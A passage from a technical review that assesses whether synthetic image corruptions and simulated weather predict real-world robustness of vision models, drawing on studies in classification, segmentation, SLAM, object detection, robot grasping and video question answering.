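In the 2021 study by Laugros and colleagues, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P both had correlations above 0.85 with ImageNetV2, while the 2020 study found only 0.24 for corruptions. The results probably differ mainly because the studies measured robustness differently. Laugros and colleagues used the drop in accuracy from clean to shifted images. More accurate models tend to lose less on both corrupted images and ImageNetV2, so the two drops can be closely related even if corruption robustness contributes nothing. The 2020 study used effective robustness, which removes the influence of clean accuracy and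 leaves almost no difference between models on ImageNetV2.

Laugros and colleagues say that comparing drops in accuracy is fair only if the models have similar clean accuracy, and that theirs do. But their list includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images. Models matching these descriptions have clean accuracies of 62.4% and 84.2% in the 2020 study.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their study, its correlation with corruption robustness was 0.35 across all models but 0.76 for a subset that used robustness methods other than adversarial training. They also confirmed that DeepAugment combined with AugMix helps on ImageNet-R, where it gave ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points, but they found no such benefit on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two research teams therefore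 agree on what DeepAugment does and differ mainly in which natural shift they emphasise.

| Study | Measure | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Effective robustness | 204, many with robustness measures | Little transfer from corruptions to ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Error rate | Mostly versions of ResNet-50 | Augmentation helps with renditions and real blur, but not with new places |
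| Laugros and colleagues | Drop in accuracy | 21 of various designs | Balanced corruptions predict several natural shifts better |

Effective robustness, like the relative mCE, is more useful for comparing training methods than for choosing between finished models, because the number of mistakes matters most in that choice. Clean accuracy already predicts that number very well for photographs like those in ImageNetV2, so a corruption test adds little.

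### Models trained on web-scale data

These three studies mainly describe models trained on ImageNet, and Li and colleagues note that the older test sets have become less challenging for web-trained models. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have recalculated the 0.24 correlation for web-trained models, so it is unclear whether it still holds.

The calculation would also be difficult to repeat for a model trained on images from the web. Effective robustness compares a model with others trained on the same ordinary images, but a web-trained model may never have used ImageNet's training set. Its training data may also include images like those in the new tests. Training on Instagram images lowered a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains many paintings and cartoons, which ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out. ImageNet-R may therefore differ little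 from the Instagram model's training data.

Newer studies provide some indirect evidence. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, estimate a model's accuracy on images without labels. They collect the model's class probabilities for $n$ images and $k$ classes in a matrix $P$ and calculate

$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}},$$

where $\|P\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. With at least as many images as classes, the score is 1 if the model is fully confident about every image and uses all the classes equally often. If it confidently gives the same answer every time, the score with 1,000 classes is only about 0.03.

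On corrupted ImageNet images, this score closely followed the true accuracy of two versions of the web-trained model CLIP ($R^2$ of 0.964 and 0.989). The researchers also found that results on natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, lay close to the line fitted to the corrupted-image results. Their plotted example for these sets is DenseNet, a network trained on ImageNet, so the evidence for CLIP on natural images is less direct.

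This result answers a different question from the 2020 study. It suggests that corrupted images can help a developer estimate how often one model is wrong on new images, but it doesn't show that the model with the best ImageNet-C score will also do best on them. The estimate becomes less reliable when a few classes dominate the images, as they may in driving scenes.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) suggests that controlled tests can overstate how well a model handles real-world images. Pretraining raised a ResNet-18's score from 62.4 to 81.5 on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 53.9 to 61.6 on real-world ones. Large pretrained models also did well on the controlled datasets but were often less effective on the real-world ones.

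The kind of pretraining may matter as well as the size of the dataset. Dünkel and colleagues generated images with weather and style changes and found that models pretrained without labels were more robust to these changes than models pretrained with labels on a larger dataset.

### Changing the camera and the light

A photographer can brighten a dark picture by raising the ISO, slowing the shutter or widening the aperture. A higher ISO adds noise, a slower shutter blurs anything that moves, and a wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus. ImageNet-C imitates some of these effects, and a test with a real camera can show whether the imitation is good enough.

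*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a test set made with a physical camera. The team displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The original labels still apply, as they do when software alters the images, but the noise and exposure errors are real.

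The researchers then continued training a ResNet-50 on small sets of images and compared its accuracy on the two benchmarks:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and mirrored | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With simple colour changes added | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix also added | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropped, resized and mirrored, half real recaptures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
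| All augmentations, half real recaptures | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by almost six points but lowered it on the real photographs by about one. Training on real recaptures raised accuracy on the real photographs by about six points. Someone who used ImageNet-C to choose a training method would have picked the wrong one for this camera. But the recaptures came from the same studio as the test photographs, so training on them gave the same kind of advantage as training on a benchmark's own corruptions.

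A comparison of finished models in the same study suggests the opposite. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 61.4% across the manual camera settings, while an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 50.2%. But the paper lists a larger pretraining dataset for the augmented model, so the augmentation may not explain all of the difference.

Models trained on web-scale data did better but still lost accuracy. The largest model from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fell from 94.7% on the original images to 79.1% with the camera's automatic exposure. The largest DINOv2 model fell from 94.7% to 84.3%. With the best manual settings, both recovered to over 94%, so they could still recognise the original images on the screen.

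ImageNet-ES also tests shift detectors on real camera changes. ViM, a newer method, was the best of five at recognising new kinds of object, but it accepted many photographs taken at settings where the classifier was almost always wrong. The classifier's plain confidence separated right from wrong answers better than ViM did. A detector that is better at recognising new classes therefore isn't necessarily better at detecting bad exposure.

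Photographing a glowing screen isn't quite the same as photographing an object, so Baek and three other researchers made a successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of printed pictures. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes the dataset. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), it has six lighting conditions instead of two.

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, checked how much its results depend on the way the pictures were printed and photographed. They chose 20 of its images, printed them at two sizes and photographed each print with two zoom settings, under five light levels. These are the accuracies with automatic exposure:

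| Photographs | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | OpenCLIP, base size | DINOv2, largest | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 11.7% | 26.0% | 37.8% | 53.3% | 28.4% |
| Small print, wide view | 20.0% | 64.3% | 59.7% | 89.0% | 53.9% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 30.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 92.7% | 60.9% |
| Large print, wide view | 70.0% | 71.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 86.3% |
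| Large print, zoomed in | 71.3% | 71.7% | 100% | 95.0% | 87.6% |

Print size alone changed the average by about 30 points. The original photographs look darker and blurrier than the new ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including poorer prints, different cameras and an exposure meter that responded to the white page around the picture. They couldn't separate these causes because the full details of the original procedure aren't public.

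In the two ResNet-50 columns, the augmented model led by 44 points on small prints with a wide view, but by no more than one point on large prints. The small prints had lost fine detail and showed printing artefacts, which resemble some of the damage in ImageNet-C, while the large prints were much clearer. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 20 pictures, but the pattern fits the earlier results: augmentation helps on real photographs when their defects resemble those the model was trained to handle.

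The way the photographs were taken also changed the benchmark's main conclusion. The 2025 paper introduced Lens, which chooses the camera settings at which the classifier is most confident. On the released versions of the 20 images, Lens scored 49.0% and automatic exposure 28.4%. In all four new sets, automatic exposure was slightly better. Automatic exposure also scored higher in a small trial with real objects instead of prints, by 62.5% to 51.4%, but Yuan and colleagues used only a model dog, a model frog and two model cars.

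## Do synthetic tests predict performance in real weather and darkness?

ImageNet-C includes simulated snow, but none of its corruptions imitates a change of location, such as a shopfront in France. A synthetic test should therefore have a better chance of predicting how a model copes with bad weather than with new places or drawing styles. Developers may want it to predict how much performance will fall, which of several models will do best, how a model will fail, or whether a change to the model will help. A test can succeed at one of these and fail at another, for example by ranking models correctly but underestimating how much performance they all lose.

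### Segmentation in snow, fog and darkness

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* covers 26 combinations of segmentation design and backbone, from U-Net (2015) to newer designs such as SegFormer and InternImage. All the networks had trained on clear Cityscapes photographs. The researchers applied the fifteen standard corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images and scored each network on the results. They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. They then scored the same networks on ACDC's real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of mIoU scores:

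| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Each network's score on its worst corruption predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did. Two other accuracy measures gave overall correlations between 0.69 and 0.86. The researchers conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable way to compare models without having to photograph real bad weather or darkness.

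The results for individual conditions don't support such a broad conclusion. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between networks that a straight line accounts for, is 75% for snow but only 12% for fog and 7% for night. None of the fifteen corruptions imitates rain, so the study has no separate result for it.

Brightness is an odd stand-in for night because it makes every image lighter, so the 0.270 is little evidence of how well a proper simulation of darkness would work. The fog result is more informative, and the weak relationship makes sense because the benchmark's fog does not vary with distance.

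Surprisingly, simulated frost predicted real fog better than simulated fog did. The researchers suggest that laying a partly transparent picture of ice over a photograph changes it in much the same way as fog, but the result could also be due to chance. If the 26 networks were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.40 to 0.84 for frost. The true intervals are probably wider, because many of the networks are closely related (six are versions of SegFormer). Even so, snow's interval, from 0.72 to 0.94, is clearly above zero.

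### Do altered images predict more than clean ones?

All these correlations use raw scores, which are not corrected for clean accuracy as effective robustness is. The correlations may therefore arise because generally better networks do better on both tests. If the networks' clean scores had a correlation of 0.87 with both their simulated-weather and real-weather scores, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76 between simulated and real weather, almost exactly the study's overall figure.

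A partial correlation removes this influence. With $S$ for the simulated score, $R$ for the real one and $C$ for the clean one, it is

$$r_{SR\cdot C} = \frac{r_{SR} - r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}.$$

In the example, the result is close to zero. The segmentation study makes no such adjustment, so the 0.759 doesn't show whether the corruptions add anything to an ordinary accuracy test. But general quality can't matter equally in every condition, because then results in simulated fog would also track results in real fog, and that correlation is low.

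Scores from a newer study, *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), make it possible to check how much the alterations add. The study gave 23 multimodal models multiple-choice questions about two sets of videos. One set contains everyday and driving videos with simulated disturbances, along with the unaltered originals. The other contains 572 real driving videos, nearly all recorded at night or in rain, snow or fog.

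In the published scores for these 23 models, accuracy on the real videos has a correlation of about 0.87 with accuracy on the altered videos, or 0.86 using only the altered driving videos. Its correlation with accuracy on the unaltered videos is 0.88, so the simulated disturbances were no better than the unaltered videos for predicting the models' overall ranking.

The high correlation also hides some consistent reversals. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat the 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2 in every simulated driving condition and lost to it in every real one:

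| Condition | MiniCPM, simulated | Cosmos, simulated | MiniCPM, real | Cosmos, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 64.3% | 60.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Snow | 62.5% | 58.8% | 67.6% | 71.9% |
| Night | 65.3% | 63.1% | 69.3% | 74.3% |
| Fog | 63.3% | 62.7% | 74.3% | 86.3% |

Among larger models, Gemma 4 led Cosmos-Reason2 by 3.4 to 7.0 points in the simulated conditions but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the real ones. He et al. point out that the two sets differ in their scenes and questions as well as their weather. The Cosmos models did relatively better in all four real conditions, so they may be better at the roads or questions in the real set. A lead of a few points on altered videos poorly predicted which of two similar models would do better on real ones.

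There is some evidence that rankings under simulated sensor noise carry over to real noise. *RobustSpring* (2025) tests programs that estimate optical flow, the movement of each pixel from one video frame to the next. It measured how much simulated noise changed each program's estimates, then compared each program's errors on the noisiest tenth of the frames in KITTI, a driving dataset, with its errors on less noisy frames. Programs that were relatively robust to simulated noise were mostly robust on the real frames too. FlowFormer did better on the real frames than its simulated result suggested, possibly because its training data included KITTI. The paper made no such check for rain and snow, which disrupted the programs most in simulation.

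### Tracking a moving camera

A robot without a satellite signal may have to use its camera to work out where it is. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) does this by estimating the camera's path while building a map of the surroundings. Errors can accumulate because the program bases later estimates on earlier ones.

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026), which shares two authors with the segmentation study, tested three SLAM systems that use a single camera. ORB-SLAM2 uses hand-written rules to follow distinctive points, such as corners, and corrects its path when it recognises a place it has already visited. DPVO uses a neural network to follow small patches of the image, but adjusts only the recent part of the path. DROID-SLAM uses a neural network to match whole images and can readjust the entire path.

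The researchers made 115 altered versions of one KITTI route. They used thirteen simple pixel edits, seven geometry-aware effects and three combinations, such as rain with a contrast change, each at five severities. To score a system, they shifted, rotated and rescaled its path to fit the true one as closely as possible. The rescaling is necessary because a single camera can't tell a small scene nearby from a large one far away. The error is then

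$$\mathrm{APE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|p_i - \hat p_i\|^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the camera's true position at moment $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the estimated one. If half the positions are exactly right and half are 10 metres off, the error is about 7.1 metres.

The type of alteration largely determined which of the two neural systems looked better:

| Type of alteration | DPVO more accurate | DROID-SLAM more accurate |
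|---|---|---|
| Simple pixel edits | 30 of 43 settings | 13 of 43 |
| Geometry-aware effects | 0 of 33 | 33 of 33 |
| Combined effects | 1 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

A developer who tested with simple edits would probably choose DPVO, while one who tested with geometry-aware effects would choose DROID-SLAM. To find out which choice holds up in real conditions, Thomas and colleagues ran both systems on recordings from 4Seasons, a driving dataset that covers different seasons and weather. They used a cloudy afternoon as a reference and compared three other recordings with the combined effects:

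| Simulated condition | More accurate system | Real condition | More accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

They conclude that the rain and fog simulations pointed to a real difference between the systems, but the lighting simulation pointed to the wrong system. They do not claim that simulations can predict the size of real errors.

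With only three comparisons, though, coin tosses would get at least two right half of the time. The real recordings also come from different routes, and the route can affect which system does better even in clear weather. On unaltered KITTI videos, DPVO was much better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another. The reversal in the evening may therefore be due to the route rather than the light.

The evening result also doesn't fit the idea that more physical detail makes a better test. DPVO outperformed DROID-SLAM in the real evening conditions, and it did so at every severity tested when only brightness or only contrast was changed. Under the geometry-aware low-light effect, DROID-SLAM did better at every severity tested. In this one case, the crudest edits matched the real ranking, perhaps by luck.

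The 33 out of 33 result is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from seven effects on a single route. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres as simulated rain increased from severity 1 to 5. The researchers suggest that the rain changed which parts of the image the system could use.

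### Failing openly and drifting silently

The SLAM systems also failed in different ways. ORB-SLAM2 produced a usable path in only 62 of 101 attempts on altered videos, and never did so on videos with Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow. DPVO and DROID-SLAM always produced a path, but the path was often more than 100 metres off under geometry-aware and combined effects.

If a tracker reports that it has lost its position, a car can slow down, use other sensors or try to find its position again. If the tracker instead outputs a smooth but wrong path, the rest of the car's software may have no way to detect the error. Small errors between frames can add up to a large one. A heading error of one degree is hard to notice from one frame to the next, but after a kilometre it puts the estimated position about 17 metres to the side of the true one.

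Averaging the position errors alone would hide this difference, because the attempts in which ORB-SLAM2 produced no path would not count against it. It might then look better than a system that produced a path with a moderate error. Thomas and colleagues therefore report separately how often each system produced a path and how accurate the path was.

DPVO and DROID-SLAM calculate confidence values for the image matches they use, but their developers didn't train these values to show whether the whole estimated path is right. Anyone who wants to use the values in a runtime monitor would first have to check that they fall when the estimated path drifts.

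A robot that needs only a rough position may get more use from a path with a 10-metre error than from no path, so an open failure isn't always better than drift. The neural systems' drift is also only partly due to the disturbances. On eleven unaltered KITTI routes, the median error was 64.9 metres for DPVO and 82.0 for DROID-SLAM, compared with 8.2 for ORB-SLAM2. But ORB-SLAM2 can also drift without warning, as it did on one of these routes, where its error was 518 metres.

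The comparison with real weather covers only DPVO and DROID-SLAM, so it doesn't show whether ORB-SLAM2 also loses track in real snow or rain. Simulated disturbances are therefore useful for discovering that a system can fail silently, but there is little evidence that they predict how it will fail in a particular real condition.

### How much will performance fall?

An object-detection study from 2021 shows how hard it is to compare losses in simulated and real weather. Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, tested YOLOv3 on KITTI images with physically rendered rain and fog, and on real images from three other driving datasets. The ordinary score below is for unaltered images on KITTI and for daytime images on the other datasets:

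| Dataset | Condition | Ordinary mAP | mAP in condition | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Simulated rain | 77.5 | 69.0 | 89% |
| KITTI | Simulated fog | 77.5 | 34.2 | 44% |
| nuScenes | Real rain | 66.8 | 60.2 | 90% |
| nuScenes | Real night | 66.8 | 41.7 | 62% |
| Waymo | Real night | 35.5 | 21.9 | 62% |
| A\*3D | Real night | 68.9 | 36.5 | 53% |

The shares for simulated and real rain are almost identical, but this is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. The loss grew when Mirza and colleagues increased the simulated rainfall rate, so a different rate would have produced a different share. The detectors also had different training data, since the nuScenes detector's included rainy and night-time images and the KITTI detector's included only clear ones.

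The loss in real rain can vary widely. In tests by Tremblay and colleagues, YOLOv2, an older detector, lost half its score on rainy nuScenes images, while YOLOv3 lost only a tenth. A simulation can at best predict the loss for one detector, camera and amount of rain.

Testers can at least simulate weather at realistic strengths. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count the people in a photograph, uses real pictures to set the strength of its rain and snow. It selects two measurable properties that distinguish real rain from clear weather, and two that distinguish real snow. Every simulated severity must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values, which rules out rain far heavier than any in the real pictures. But a simulated image can match real rain on both measurements and still cause different mistakes than real rain does.

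*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports on more than 10,000 simulated driving scenarios and a much smaller set of trials with a physical vehicle. The physical vehicle's perception also got worse, as the researchers expected from the simulations, which supports the direction of the simulated effect but not its size.

The best evidence that edited images can predict the size of a loss comes from a robot arm in a laboratory. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, wanted to know how often the arm would succeed at grasping objects after a change to its surroundings, without having to try each change on the robot. Their method has four steps:

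1. An image editor alters ordinary camera images to show the change, such as a blue table or a person standing nearby. It makes four attempts at each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
2. A program measures how far each edited image lies from ordinary training images, using the values inside the robot's own control network.
3. The program flags images whose distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags matches the robot's ordinary failure rate, about 35%.
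4. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that the program does not flag.

For example, if the program flags 90 of 100 images edited to show a higher table, the predicted success rate is 10%. Raising or lowering the real table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference.

The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 physical trials, covering twelve changes and two control networks. Predicted and measured success differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one network and 19 for the other. The correlations between the predicted and measured rankings of the twelve changes were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. With only about 20 trials per change, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the 10-point average difference could be mostly noise.

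They also replaced the edited images with real photographs of each change, though with only about 20 per change instead of 100. The average differences were 20 and 21 points, so the edited images did no worse. This suggests the editing wasn't the main source of error.

The method used different settings for the two networks. If the researchers chose these settings after seeing the trial results, the predictions may look more accurate than they would be on a new robot. The changes were limited to coloured light, table colour, table height, a nearby person and unfamiliar objects, and the editor changed the colour of the light without changing the shadows. Nobody seems to have shown comparable accuracy for rain, fog or night on a road.

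### Will a fix work in real conditions?

Training on simulated weather can improve a model's performance in simulated weather without improving it in real weather. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) used estimated distances to add fog to about 270,000 driving images from the Waymo Open Dataset. Detectors trained on these images did better in simulated fog than those trained on the clear originals. On 1,140 photographs of real fog from another dataset, Faster R-CNN scored 6.5 mAP after training on clear images, 6.3 after training on fog of one thickness and 5.9 after training on fog of several thicknesses.

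These scores are all too low for any of the detectors to be of much use, partly because the photographs came from a different region. Still, testing only in simulated fog would have misled a developer into expecting an improvement.

Mohamed and Huang then continued training the detectors on real foggy images. With the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, those first trained on simulated fog scored 24.5 and 24.9, while a detector without this earlier stage scored 25.5. Raising the learning rate tenfold turned the disadvantage into a gain of up to 1.2 points. No detector in the comparison was first trained on clear Waymo images, so the gain may come from the additional street scenes rather than the fog.

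People preferred the new simulated fog to an older method's in 93% of comparisons, but the researchers found no significant difference between detectors trained on the two kinds of fog.

He et al. had more success with video questions. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a multimodal model, on about 31,000 questions about artificially disturbed videos. Its accuracy on the real adverse videos rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, with gains in all four named conditions. The main results don't include a model trained on the same questions with clear videos, so part of the gain may come from training on this type of question rather than on disturbed videos.

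Their tests of different training settings show why a developer shouldn't choose a fix by its synthetic score alone:

| Learning rate | Passes through the data | Simulated disturbances | Real conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| High | 2 | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Low | 2 | 87.3% | 81.8% |

The last two versions score nearly the same on simulated disturbances but almost seven points apart on real ones. With the high learning rate, longer training raised the simulated score and lowered the real one, until the model handled real disturbances worse than before any of this training. Testing on a small set of real videos would have revealed the problem.

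Training on fully computer-generated scenes can also improve detection in real images. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) used a game engine to make 55,187 images for training detectors to spot drones in different seasons and weather. On real images, the detectors missed fewer drones and raised fewer false alarms, especially when the new images supplemented general synthetic ones. A game engine builds the whole scene along with its weather, so this result doesn't show that editing weather into photographs would work as well.

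Developers can also use simulated images to decide which real data to collect. Majumdar and colleagues' method predicted that one of the control networks would do worst with blue light, a blue table or a different table height. They recorded about 100 new demonstrations under each change and continued the network's training. Its success rate became two to seven times as high under these changes, and two to five times as high under other colours of light and table. They did not compare this with training on the same number of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much the predictions contributed. But the approach carries less risk than training on edited images, because the robot learns only from real ones.

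### Operating conditions and safety standards

Dario and colleagues say that safety standards for machine learning in critical systems are still evolving. They take the idea of an operational design domain from European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidance. This domain is the set of conditions in which a system should work, and it can include limits on place, time of day and environment. They also report that safety authorities recommend training data that represent this domain.

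A system's domain, the conditions in which it is permitted to operate, determines what an altered image can be evidence for. The runway detector's domain includes only clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather. Testing it with simulated fog can show whether a monitor detects that the aircraft has left these conditions, but it can't justify landing in fog. To add fog to the domain, a developer would need to know how often the system finds the runway at a given visibility. That requires predicting how much performance drops, and there is little real-world evidence so far that simulated weather can predict this.

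Unaltered synthetic images can also fall outside the domain. Only 64% of the 12,212 computer-generated training images in the runway dataset met the limits on the aircraft's position and angle, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. The dataset's test set also includes real landing footage, but they excluded that footage because the detector had trained only on synthetic images. Their results therefore don't show whether the monitors would work on a real approach, even in clear weather.
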